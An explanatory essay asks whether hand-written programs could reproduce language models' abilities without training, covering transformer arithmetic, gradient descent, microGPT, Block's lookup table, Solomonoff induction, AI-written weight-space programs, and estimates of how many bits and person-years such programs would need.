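# Can the abilities of language models be reproduced by hand-written programs, without training?

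## Language models, training and weights

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. It writes answers, computer code and arguments by adding each predicted piece to the text and predicting again. ChatGPT and similar chatbots work this way. The predictions depend on a very long list of numbers called the model's weights. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a person, sets the weights by making many small adjustments that fit the predictions to a large body of text.

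People wrote the program that trains a model and the program that does the arithmetic with the finished weights, but nobody wrote the rules by which the model answers a question about Darwin or finds a bug in code. Researchers once intended to write such rules by hand. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) says that hand-built symbolic structures dominated the field from roughly 1965 to the early 1990s. Whether rules of that kind could do what today's models do depends a good deal on what the weights contain, and therefore on how a model runs and how training works.

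### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, say "all", and appends it. Then it computes new probabilities for the longer text, where "the" has a probability of 0.77. It repeats these steps until the model produces a special end marker.

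The units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are a single token. Words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. In the textbook's example, a German title of 12 words becomes 27 tokens.

Predicting the next word can produce answers to questions because, in ordinary text, answers tend to follow questions. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next word, and "Darwin" is likely after that. To complete "The square root of 4 is" correctly, a program must either do some arithmetic or have the sentence stored from earlier text, and the correct answer alone does not show which method it used.

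A model trained only to predict text can respond to a request with another request instead of an answer. When a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a request to explain the theory of gravity. Developers therefore train the model further after this first stage, called pretraining. They use instructions paired with good responses, then pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and then problems, such as mathematics, whose answers a program can check. Every stage adjusts the same weights, and none adds hand-written rules to the network.

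### What the weights do

A weight is a number that the network multiplies something by. Loosely, the word also covers biases, which the network adds. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Since a network can only calculate with numbers, it first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. The entries of the table are weights too. The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. In the transformer, the network design behind most language models, each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer.

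The attention layer moves information from one word to another. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, use the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it" as an example. The word "it" could mean the chicken, if the sentence continues "was too tired", or the road, if it continues "was too wide", so a useful vector for "it" should draw on both. The layer multiplies each word's vector by three tables of weights to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then scores each earlier word by multiplying the query of "it" with that word's key, entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the square root of the number of entries. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1 by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.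 The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share.

Here is the calculation with invented numbers, for a query of (1, 2) and only three of the earlier words:

| Earlier word | Key | Query times key | Divided by √2 | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chicken | (2, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.62 | (1, 0) |
| road | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 0.31 | (0, 1) |
| because | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.07 | (0, 0) |

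The output is (0.62, 0.31), about twice as much "chicken" as "road". A real attention layer includes the current word among the candidates and runs several of these calculations in parallel, each with its own weights.

The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time and looks at no other word. It multiplies the vector by one table of weights, replaces every negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by a second table. As a formula, with W₁ and W₂ for the tables, b₁ and b₂ for the biases and ReLU for the step that removes negatives:

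FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Suppose the input is (0.62, 0.31), as above, and the biases are zero. Let the first table subtract the second number from the first, which gives 0.31, and the first from the second, which gives −0.31 and becomes zero. Let the second table multiply both results by 10. The output is (3.1, 0), which favours the chicken much more strongly than the input did.

Weights of 1, −1 and 10 are easy to read as the rule "compare the two and keep the winner." The weight tables in a large trained model have thousands of rows, and nobody chose the entries to mean anything.

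Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so the vector for "it" accumulates information from layer to layer. After the last block, another table of weights turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

### How training sets the weights

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For language models, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and as the probability approaches 0 the loss grows without limit.

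Gradient descent is the method for reducing it. For each weight, the program calculates the slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Then it moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that people set in advance. The textbook's chapter *Logistic Regression* works through one training step on a model that estimates the probability that a review is positive. The model has two weights and a bias, and its inputs are the number of positive words in the review, 3, and the number of negative words, 2. It multiplies each count by its weight, adds the results and the bias, and converts the sum into a probability. The weights and bias all start at zero, so the initial probability is 0.5.

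The review is positive, so the right answer was 1 and the error is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The slope for each weight is the error times its input, or −1.5 and −1.0, and the slope for the bias is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.15 and 0.10 and the bias becomes 0.05. On the same review, the sum is now 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.05 = 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.67. The loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.40.

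The weight for *negative* words went up, a change no one writing the rule by hand would make. According to the chapter, later reviews with many negative words and bad verdicts should pull this weight below zero. Any sensible rule that ends up in the weights is the sum of many steps.

In a transformer, the same procedure applies to every weight at once. A weight may be many layers away from the loss, so the program multiplies the rates of change along the path between them. This calculation is called backpropagation.

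The review model's loss has a single lowest point, which gradient descent can find from any starting weights. The loss of a network with several layers, such as a transformer, may have many low points, so the result can depend on the starting weights. Training programs begin with small random weights and shuffle the order of the training texts. A computer's "random" numbers come from a formula that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the random seed. Changing the seed changes the initial weights, the order of the data, or both.

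The choice of seed seems to have little effect on how well a model predicts. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones, covering ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training went much the same way across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar result for a model of 300 million weights. The final loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008 over five runs that varied both the starting weights and the data order, and varying only one of the two gave nearly as much spread. Two runs with similar losses may still have learned different methods of predicting.

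### The trainer, the runner and the learned algorithm

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) implements the whole process in 200 lines of Python, without a machine-learning library. The program trains a small transformer on 32,033 first names and then generates new ones. Its tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker for the start and end of a name. The network has 4,192 weights: 1,024 in the attention layer, 2,048 in the feed-forward layer, and the rest in the lookup tables and the output table.

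At the first step, with random weights, the loss is 3.37, about what random guessing among 27 tokens would give. After 1,000 steps of one name each, which take roughly a minute on a laptop, the loss is around 2.37. This means the typical probability of the correct letter has risen from 1 in 27 to about 1 in 11. The program then prints names such as "kamon", "karai" and "vialan".

Three things are easy to confuse in a language model, and a file this short makes it possible to pull them apart.

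The training procedure is the loop in the middle of the file. It takes a name, computes the loss and the slopes, and adjusts all 4,192 weights. (It uses Adam, a refinement of gradient descent that keeps running averages of the slopes.)

The program that runs the network consists of a function of a few dozen lines and a short loop that draws a letter and feeds it back in. The training loop calls the same function. Once training is over, a user who has saved the weights can delete the training loop and the list of names, and the program will still produce names. Running a model does not change its weights. Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever a chat assistant picks up during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends.

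The learned algorithm is how that function, with those particular 4,192 numbers, computes a guess about the next letter from "k, a, r". It is not written on any line of the file. The function did not change during training, so the drop in loss from 3.37 to 2.37 came from changes to the numbers.

Karpathy's code has no line about vowels, consonants or spelling. The names it trains on can be replaced with a list of cities or short poems without changing the rest of the code. Regularities such as "q" going with "u", or the rarity of three consonants in a row, come only from the data. Karpathy also writes that the model learns no explicit rules, just a probability distribution that happens to reflect them. That may well be right, but it is a claim about the learned algorithm, so confirming it would require examining the weights, not just reading the 200 lines of code.

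The human-written code also stays short as the network grows. Two lines of microGPT set the number of blocks, or layers, and the width, which is the length of each vector. The number of weights in each block is 12 times the square of the width, or 3,072 at microGPT's width of 16. Karpathy describes production models as having widths above 10,000 and more than 100 layers. If those two lines were changed to a width of 10,000 and 100 layers, the same code would define a network of 120 billion weights.

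MicroGPT could not train a network of 120 billion numbers in any reasonable time, because it handles one number at a time in plain Python. Developers need thousands of graphics processors running for months, and a good deal of extra engineering to keep them in constant use. In Karpathy's view, none of this changes the core algorithm. Even a code base ten thousand times longer than microGPT would have only two million lines, while the network has 120 billion numbers, none of them written by a person.

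People who say that "we know how language models work" are usually right about the trainer and the runner. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Sean Trott describes having a manuscript criticised by a reviewer who thought more research on the mechanisms of transformer language models was unnecessary because their workings were already more or less known. Trott grants that researchers know the training objective, the rule for adjusting the weights and, for open models, the value of every weight and every operation performed on it. But they mostly lack an account of how those weights produce the behaviour, which is part of what people mean when they call models "grown".

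That gap leaves three questions. Could a hand-written program match a language model's range of abilities at a feasible size and speed? Why can people write and read every line of the training procedure without learning what algorithm it produces? And what would it mean to understand that algorithm?

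## What would count as a hand-written equivalent

If the question is taken literally, a hand-written program could match a language model in several ways, though nobody would find them satisfying. Each has a fault that people who ask the question surely mean to exclude, so the faults are a good guide to what a proper definition needs.

### Answers that are true but trivial

A person could copy a trained model exactly by typing its weights into a file, but every number would still come from training, not from the typist's decisions. At five seconds per number, typing the 4,192 weights of Karpathy's microGPT would take about six hours. At one number per second, typing the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 13,000 years without breaks.

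The training script has the same fault, though it is less obvious. People wrote the whole script, and with enough text and computing time it produces a program that can discuss Darwin. But all of that program's information about Darwin comes from the text, just as microGPT's spelling patterns came from its list of names.

People could write every entry in a lookup table themselves. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a team of programmers who list every typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one party's remarks make sense. To keep that party's personality consistent, they might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. A judge types sentence A. The machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that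 begin with A, B, C, and it continues this way after each new remark.

Block used the machine to argue that sensible conversation is not enough for intelligence, because it "has the intelligence of a toaster". A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. The dispute does not need to be settled here, because a table with the right entries would have the conversational ability, whatever else it lacked.

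A lookup table with a reply to every possible text would be too large to build. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different texts of 100 tokens, and the table needs an entry for each. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The table would still be too large if it left out gibberish. Block takes an hour's conversation to be 100 sentences, guesses that 10¹⁵ sentences of 20 words make sense, and arrives at 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. If the table stored a single reply to each remark, only the judge's 50 sentences would vary, but that would still leave 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. Block accepts that memory-saving tricks only delay the point at which the table becomes too large, but the argument about intelligence requires only that the machine be logically possible.

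Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, goes to the other extreme: a method of prediction that fits in a paragraph. Take some fixed computer and consider every program that could run on it. Keep the programs whose output begins with the text so far. Give a program of *n* bits a weight of 1/2ⁿ, so that a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. Then, writing the text as zeros and ones:

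probability that the next symbol is 1 = weight of the kept programs that print 1 next ÷ weight of all the kept programs

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes Solomonoff induction as a mixture of all computable probability measures, a class that includes essentially any conceivable natural environment. According to *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, it quickly learns to predict any computable sequence optimally.

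Nobody can run it, because some programs go on forever without printing anything more, and no general method can tell which of the programs still running will eventually print the right text. Waiting longer improves the estimate of each weight, which can only rise as more programs print their output, but the ratio of the two estimates can rise or fall. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) proves that the predictions are computable only in the limit, meaning that a program can converge on them but has no general way to establish how close it is. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that this makes it impossible to build an AI system that uses the method, although approximations exist.

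An infinitely fast computer would solve the speed problem, but Solomonoff induction would still contain no information about English until it read some. It would have to learn about Darwin from a body of text, just as the training script does.

Another trivial answer is a program that does only a tiny part of what a language model can do. A pocket calculator's program is one example. It is hand-written, small and fast, and it finds square roots more reliably than many language models. Another example is the 200-line program by Joseph Weizenbaum that Block mentions, which imitated a psychiatrist by matching key words such as "father" and did well at fooling people in short conversations.

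### Breadth, authorship and feasibility

A non-learned equivalent is therefore a hand-written program that matches a language model's range of abilities at a feasible size and speed.

The breadth condition excludes the calculator. The breadth required depends on the model being matched. A program equivalent to microGPT must invent plausible first names, while one equivalent to a current chatbot must write essays, fix code and translate. It must succeed at the same tasks, but its wording can differ. Block's definition of conversational intelligence covers inputs "whatever they may be". An equivalent must likewise handle requests that its programmers did not foresee, so it has to be tested on tasks they have not seen. It can also work differently inside. Block imagines Martians who behave just like people but have quite different psychological mechanisms, and a hand-written program could differ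 from a transformer as much.

The program must have a feasible size and speed, which rules out the lookup table and Solomonoff induction. The size limit can be generous. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, and a program a thousand times larger would still fit in a data centre. The time needed to write the program is a separate difficulty, and the definition doesn't limit it.

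The authorship condition requires the author to have supplied the program's content without fitting it to data by an automatic procedure. This excludes copied weights and the output of a training script. An entry in the program is hand-written if its author had a reason, even a bad one, for giving it its value, and fitted if a procedure produced that value from data. A lexicographer who reads hundreds of quotations before writing a definition is still its author, because the definition results from the lexicographer's judgement about the quotations.

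A program can combine hand-written and fitted parts, and the condition applies to each part separately. For example, a parser might have a hand-written grammar and a table, fitted to data, for choosing between two possible readings of a sentence. Only the grammar would be evidence about what people can write down.

### Word counts, compressors and stored text

Counting words is the simplest way to build a language model, and people can do it on paper. *LLMs Unplugged* (2026) presents classroom activities in which students go through a children's book and tally in a grid how often each word follows another. If the text is "see Spot run, see Spot jump, see Jane run", the row for "see" gets two marks under "Spot" and one under "Jane", so the model gives "Spot" a probability of 2/3 after "see".

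The table is fitted to the book, even though it was written entirely by hand and without gradient descent. A probability in it is 2/3 because that is how often the event happened in the book. These fractions make the loss on the book as small as this kind of table allows, so counting reaches in one pass the point that gradient descent would approach in many steps. *LLMs Unplugged* calls the tallying the training phase.

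Someone could define "without training" as "without gradient descent", which would allow a table of counts from a corpus. That changes the question to whether one particular method of fitting is necessary, which is also reasonable to ask. The distinction matters for recent systems. Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* describes a program, written by a language model, that turns 31.8 billion tokens of text into tables without a gradient step. The tables make up over 97% of the finished model's stored bytes, and the counts in them are statistics of the corpus, although an AI wrote the program that computes them.

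An adaptive compressor is harder to judge because it starts with no counts. A compressor shortens a file by giving short codes to what is likely to come next, so it needs predictions. The Lempel-Ziv method, for example, keeps a list of phrases that have already appeared and replaces repeats with references to the list. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* lists Lempel-Ziv among the computable methods that can learn to predict some complex sequences but not others.

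The compressor's code is hand-written, but the compressor isn't equivalent to a language model. Before it has processed any text, it has no more information about *The Origin of Species* than about any other string of letters, so it fails on breadth. It might do better after processing a library, but it would then fail on authorship because its phrase list would have come from the library.

A hand-written program should be allowed to adapt to what it reads from its user during a task, because language models do this too. If a user defines a new word in a prompt, the model will use it for the rest of the conversation, and a hand-written equivalent would need the same ability. But a corpus that someone feeds the program beforehand to make it competent should count as part of the program's content.

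That line also excludes nearest-neighbour lookup, in which a program stores a large body of text, finds the passage most similar to the prompt and prints whatever came next in that passage. The program has no weights or counts, and people wrote every sentence it stores, but they wrote those sentences for other purposes. If it completes "So long and thanks for" with "all", it does so because a stored passage continued that way. No one chose "all" as the reply, whereas a programmer chose every reply in Block's table. Nearest-neighbour lookup therefore fails on authorship. It uses the data that a training run would have used, but does so when the question is asked.

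A hand-written program may still contain reference material. If a chemistry program includes a table of the elements, its author has vouched for the table as a list of facts and can explain why iron's atomic number is 26.

### Program-as-Weights

*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a user writes a description such as "classify if this is urgent" and gets back a working piece of neural network in seconds, with no training run for the new task. This looks a lot like programming, as the name suggests.

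The system is for what Zhang and colleagues call fuzzy functions, tasks that people find intuitive but that crisp rules do not fully capture. It has three networks. The first, an ordinary language model with 4 billion weights, restates the task description and adds a few examples. The second, a compiler of the same size, reads the result and produces an adapter, a set of about 38.5 million numbers that modify the third network, the interpreter. The interpreter's own 0.6 billion weights stay fixed. The user's computer attaches the adapter to the interpreter and runs the two together on each new message, without calling the compiler again.

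The compiler was trained by gradient descent. OpenAI's gpt-5.2 generated the training set, FuzzyBench, which has 10 million examples, each with a description, an input and the right output. At each step the compiler produces an adapter, which is attached to the interpreter, and the loss measures how improbable the right output is. The gradients then pass back through the interpreter to the compiler, and only the compiler's weights are updated.

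Training also set 64 pairs of number tables for each type of layer, and the compiler's output determines the proportions in which to mix them to produce the 38.5 million numbers. So a user's one-line description selects from material that training had already created.

With an adapter, the small interpreter gave exactly the right output on unseen descriptions 73.78% of the time, compared with 9.84% without one and 68.70% for a model with 32 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model write Python functions for 100 of the descriptions. For 33 of them, the Python failed all four test examples, and Program-as-Weights got 63.6% of those examples right. Because the 33 were chosen for the Python's failure, this result shows that adapters can cover some of the gaps in generated code, but not which approach is better overall.

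Program-as-Weights does not count as a hand-written program, because the user writes only a sentence and training supplied nearly everything that turns it into behaviour. Zhang and colleagues describe the compiled program as a "learned parameter blob".

The file alone would not settle whether a program was hand-written, because people cannot always tell from a program who or what wrote it. Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026), in *Compile by Training*, produce adapters in the same format by a different method. They start from the compiler's output, have large models generate examples of the task, and run 100 steps of gradient descent. On a set of difficult descriptions, this raised semantic accuracy from 22.4% to 83.6% and the time to make an adapter from 3.5 to 50.9 seconds. Adapters made by either method run the same way on the same interpreter.

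Cohen and Shapira (2026), in *Can we compress backpropagation into a model?*, trained a network that reads a task description and writes a change to another model's weights. This doesn't count as a hand-written equivalent either, because it avoids training on the new task only by relying on a network that was already trained to write such changes.

### When the author was itself trained

By late 2026 language models were also writing such programs without any special compiler. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) had them write rule-based programs, averaging 168 lines, that turn structured data into sentences. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026), a language model wrote whole theories in a logic language. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write the weights of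 small game-playing networks from scratch, with no training loop, which they call weight-space programming.

A program that sends every question to a language model and prints the answer does not count as hand-written, because it in effect contains a trained network. It is like the two-way radio that Block contrasts with his lookup table. The radio gives sensible replies only because a person at the other end hears the questions and thinks up the answers. A program that stores replies a language model composed in advance is a version of Block's table, and the number of replies it must store explodes in the same way if it has to cover a broad range of questions. The case that is difficult to classify is a compact program that uses rules or weights devised by a trained model but runs without that model.

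One argument for calling the program untrained is that no procedure adjusted its numbers to reduce an error. The writer supplied them, often for reasons a person can follow. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, says that GPT-6 Astra made one of its game networks by designing an ordinary algorithm (work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and then compiling it into weights. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, forbade fitting and search and got networks in which 93% of the numbers were exactly zero and most of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann calls them "programs in network form".

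This also separates weight-space programming from Program-as-Weights, in which the writer was trained using the errors of the network it wrote. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) similarly distinguishes weight-space programming from fast weight programmers, a design from the early 1990s in which gradient descent trains one network to output the weights of another. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, and its own weights did not change while it wrote.

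A hand-written program can draw on what its author has learned. The linguists who wrote grammars for computers had spent years hearing and reading language and being corrected. If an author's education made a program "trained", there would be no hand-written programs to ask about.

The case for calling an AI-written program untrained has to rest on the reasons behind its contents. Some people also argue that the program's origin cannot matter because a person could have typed the same program. This argument is weaker than the others because it applies equally to the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which are the standard example of something fitted.

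*Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026) treats program writing as a form of knowledge distillation, the established technique of training a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher". Here the teacher is a language model with fixed weights, and the student is a control program for tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. The paper describes the language model's knowledge as being converted into the program's structure and parameters. On this view, it would be odd to say that the program's ability arose without training, because training produced that ability in the teacher and the program holds it in a new form.

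Their results give this some support. Ten language models started from the same simple programs, which had an average score of 0.204 on 27 tasks. With the same supporting software, the final scores ranged from 0.443 to 0.728 depending on which model wrote the programs, so much of what ended up in them evidently came from the model. The supporting software also mattered. With one model held fixed, changing the software moved the score between 0.466 and 0.722. Programs written by different people would presumably vary widely in score as well.

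Block says of the lookup table that "All the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers," but he does not apply this to every machine with a designer. When the table produces a clever pun, it is one that a programmer thought of. A machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems produces answers that nobody put in, and Block counts its intelligence as its own. A rule that computes where a ball will land is far simpler, but it also gives answers that its author never worked out. So although Block's remark seems to credit training for any program a trained network writes, "echo" is a poor description of a compact AI-written algorithm, even if the AI learned the method from training data.

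The better reply to the point about human education is that it changes the subject, because human schooling is nothing like gradient descent. A program that depended on automatic training at an earlier step is little evidence of whether the world could do without such training.

A program written by an AI should count as hand-written under the definition. The authorship condition concerns how the content got into the program, not how the author learned it, and any stricter rule would be hard to write without also excluding human programmers. But any account of the program must say that a trained model wrote it, because this limits what the program is evidence for.

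A program counts as hand-written only if its writer did not fit it to data. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to set all 5,994 weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The instructions ruled out fitting, regression and search, but after each of up to 50 attempts Claude received the network's loss, its accuracy and a table of which digits it had confused, on 10,000 training images. Claude began with line detectors written from formulas and hand-drawn templates of the digits. In the best run, it then spent 22 of its 50 attempts measuring the images and rebuilt the classifier from those measurements. The network ended up largely fitted, because much of the reason for the later weights' values lies in the images.

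Programmers also run tests, but debugging is not usually called training, because the programmer has to think of a better idea when a test exposes a mistaken one. Copying in a number supplied by a measurement is fitting, even if a language model does it and writes careful comments. The control programs of Zheng and colleagues are a mixture of programming and fitting, because the process keeps a revision only if it scores higher in trial runs, and some revisions just change parameters. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) similarly warns that when an existing network is edited, a better benchmark score may come from search rather than understanding.

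Which reading is right depends on the question. Suppose an AI wrote a program of explicit rules that matched a current chatbot. The program should count as untrained for questions about the program itself, such as whether one can exist, how long it is, how fast it runs, and whether a network's weights have to come from fitting in order to work. A single example would settle whether such a program can exist. The training should count as having moved to the AI for questions about where the ability came from, such as whether programmers in 1980 could have written the program given enough time, whether a developer could skip the cost of a large training run, and whether anyone can obtain the knowledge without a trained model somewhere in the chain. The AI-written program would not answer any of these questions about origin.

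How thoroughly people can inspect a program written by a trained model depends on the program's length. They can read 168 lines in an afternoon, check every rule against what they already know, and conclude that they could have written the program themselves. In that case, using the model saved them time. Nobody could check a billion lines this way, so it would be much harder to say that training had been just a convenience.

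## How long such a program would have to be

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) estimated how long a program would have to be to play his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person by exchanging typed messages. He reported estimates of the brain's storage capacity from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the lower values and thought that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ bits, half of what he gave as the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

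Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He calculated that at that rate sixty people could do the job in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". They would have to work every day of the year, which would produce about 1.1 billion digits (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000).

Turing wanted something faster, and proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that people would have to program only the mechanism. They would need to build several child machines and keep the ones that learned best. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

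Rewards and punishments alone would teach the machine too slowly, because a teacher who can only approve or disapprove conveys at most one bit of information per verdict. Turing therefore wanted the machine to also take instructions in a symbolic language. Training on text avoids this limit differently, since each token shows which of many thousands of candidates was right. Turing also accepted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

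### What a speaker of English has learned

Turing's 10⁹ was a guess. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) gives a more detailed estimate for one part of what the program would need, a language. It estimates how many bits it takes to pick out what an adult English speaker has learned from all the possibilities open to someone who has not learned it. The best guess is 12.5 million bits, with lower and upper bounds of about 0.8 million and 41 million.

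Grammar accounts for only 697 of those bits. To estimate this, Mollica and Piantadosi took 111 textbook sentences that span the main phenomena of English syntax and added up the bits needed to specify how the words in each one are grouped into pairs. The words of "Jill's sister cried" can be grouped in two ways, so specifying the right one takes 1 bit. An eleven-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so it takes 14 bits.

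Word meanings account for 12 million bits. This figure assumes a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms, with each meaning treated as a small region in a 300-dimensional space and given 1 bit per dimension. The sounds of words, their frequencies and the list of speech sounds make up the remainder, just under half a million bits.

One person working at Turing's rate could write 12.5 million bits in under forty years. But the estimate leaves out much of what a conversational program needs, including facts about the world, the conventions of conversation, and which words are likely to follow which. The 697 bits are also only enough to specify which groupings are right, and a program would need further code to find them. Word meanings are a harder problem, because according to Mollica and Piantadosi there are "no viable accounts" of how people represent or learn them, so nobody knows how to encode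 the 12 million bits estimated for them.

### How much a network's weights can hold

Language models store facts as well as language. To measure how much they can store, researchers train them on invented facts whose information content is known exactly, then test recall. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen attributes such as birth date, university and employer. A birth date drawn at random from 67,200 possibilities carries log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits of information.

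Networks trained on each fact about 1,000 times stored around 2 bits per weight, so a birth date took up the equivalent of eight weights. The number of bits per weight was much the same for several network designs and a range of sizes. Networks trained on each fact only 100 times stored 1 bit per weight.

Other experiments give different figures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per weight. An experiment with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave 0.78 bits per weight.

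Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) report the newest measurement in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. They used random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), allowed up to 40,000 exposures, and searched for the smallest network that could learn every fact. They argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too few settings to show how capacity grows with size. Their figure for the larger sets of facts, 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight, is still close to that of Allen-Zhu and Li. Every person or place had its own token, so nearly all the weights in their largest networks were in the lookup table for tokens, and the figure may not apply to ordinary models.

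Turing's figures come to 3,000 person-years per billion bits. For a model with 7 billion weights, 2 bits per weight makes 14 billion bits, or 42,000 person-years. The other measurements give these results:

| Measurement | Bits per weight | Bits in 7 billion weights | Person-years at Turing's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.78 | 5.5 billion | 16,000 |
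| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 7 billion | 21,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 14 billion | 42,000 |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger sets of facts | 2.04–2.19 | 14–15 billion | 43,000–46,000 |
| Morris and colleagues, random sequences | 3.6 | 25 billion | 76,000 |

A project of 42,000 person-years would take 840 people fifty years. At 2 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 2.4 million person-years, or nearly 49,000 people working for fifty years. Both projects would be huge but physically possible, unlike Block's lookup table.

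The calculation gives the time needed to write out as much information as the weights can hold, not the amount of information a program with the same abilities would need. A network's capacity for random facts is an upper limit, and many facts appear too rarely in ordinary text for a model trained on it to store them at the full rate. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that mixing useful text with seven times as much junk could cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20.

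Much of what a model stores may be irrelevant to a given ability. A program that finds bugs in code, for example, doesn't need to store nearly everyone's date of birth. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain about 20.5 billion words, and they believe, without having measured it, that these hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. The program's author could also copy facts from existing reference works instead of composing them at a thousand digits a day.

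Skills seem to require fewer weights as training methods improve. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites the Densing Law, a trend in which ability per weight doubles about every three and a half months. On some standard tests, a 2026 model with 7 billion weights matches a 2023 model with 70 billion. The older model's size was therefore a poor guide to how much information those tests required, and the newer model's size may be too.

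Li found no such trend for obscure facts. The test has 1,400 questions, such as the year in which a little-known institution was founded. If newer models stored facts as efficiently as the Densing Law implies, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 models it rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li chose questions whose answers cannot be worked out from other knowledge, so we cannot infer from the result what share of a model's weights stores such facts. But a hand-written program would also need to store the answers to these questions in order to answer them.

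### Description length

The length of the shortest program that would reproduce a language model's abilities is different from the capacity of the model's weights. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints the object and stops. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that changing the programming language changes this number by at most a constant that does not depend on the object.

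A very short program can print a million zeros, but most strings can't be printed by a program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Only about one string in a thousand can be printed by a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. A program that prints 14 billion random bits will therefore almost certainly be about 14 billion bits long, whoever writes it.

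Trained weights are not a random string, because we already know a program that prints them. It contains the training code, the training data and the random seed, and it repeats the training run. Provided that the run is exactly repeatable, this gives an upper bound:

description length of the weights ≤ length of training code + length of data + length of seed + a small constant

The bound is very low for AlphaZero, a system that learned board games such as chess by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues point out that it used no human games, so there is no data to count. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, but they produce a large network that plays better than any person.

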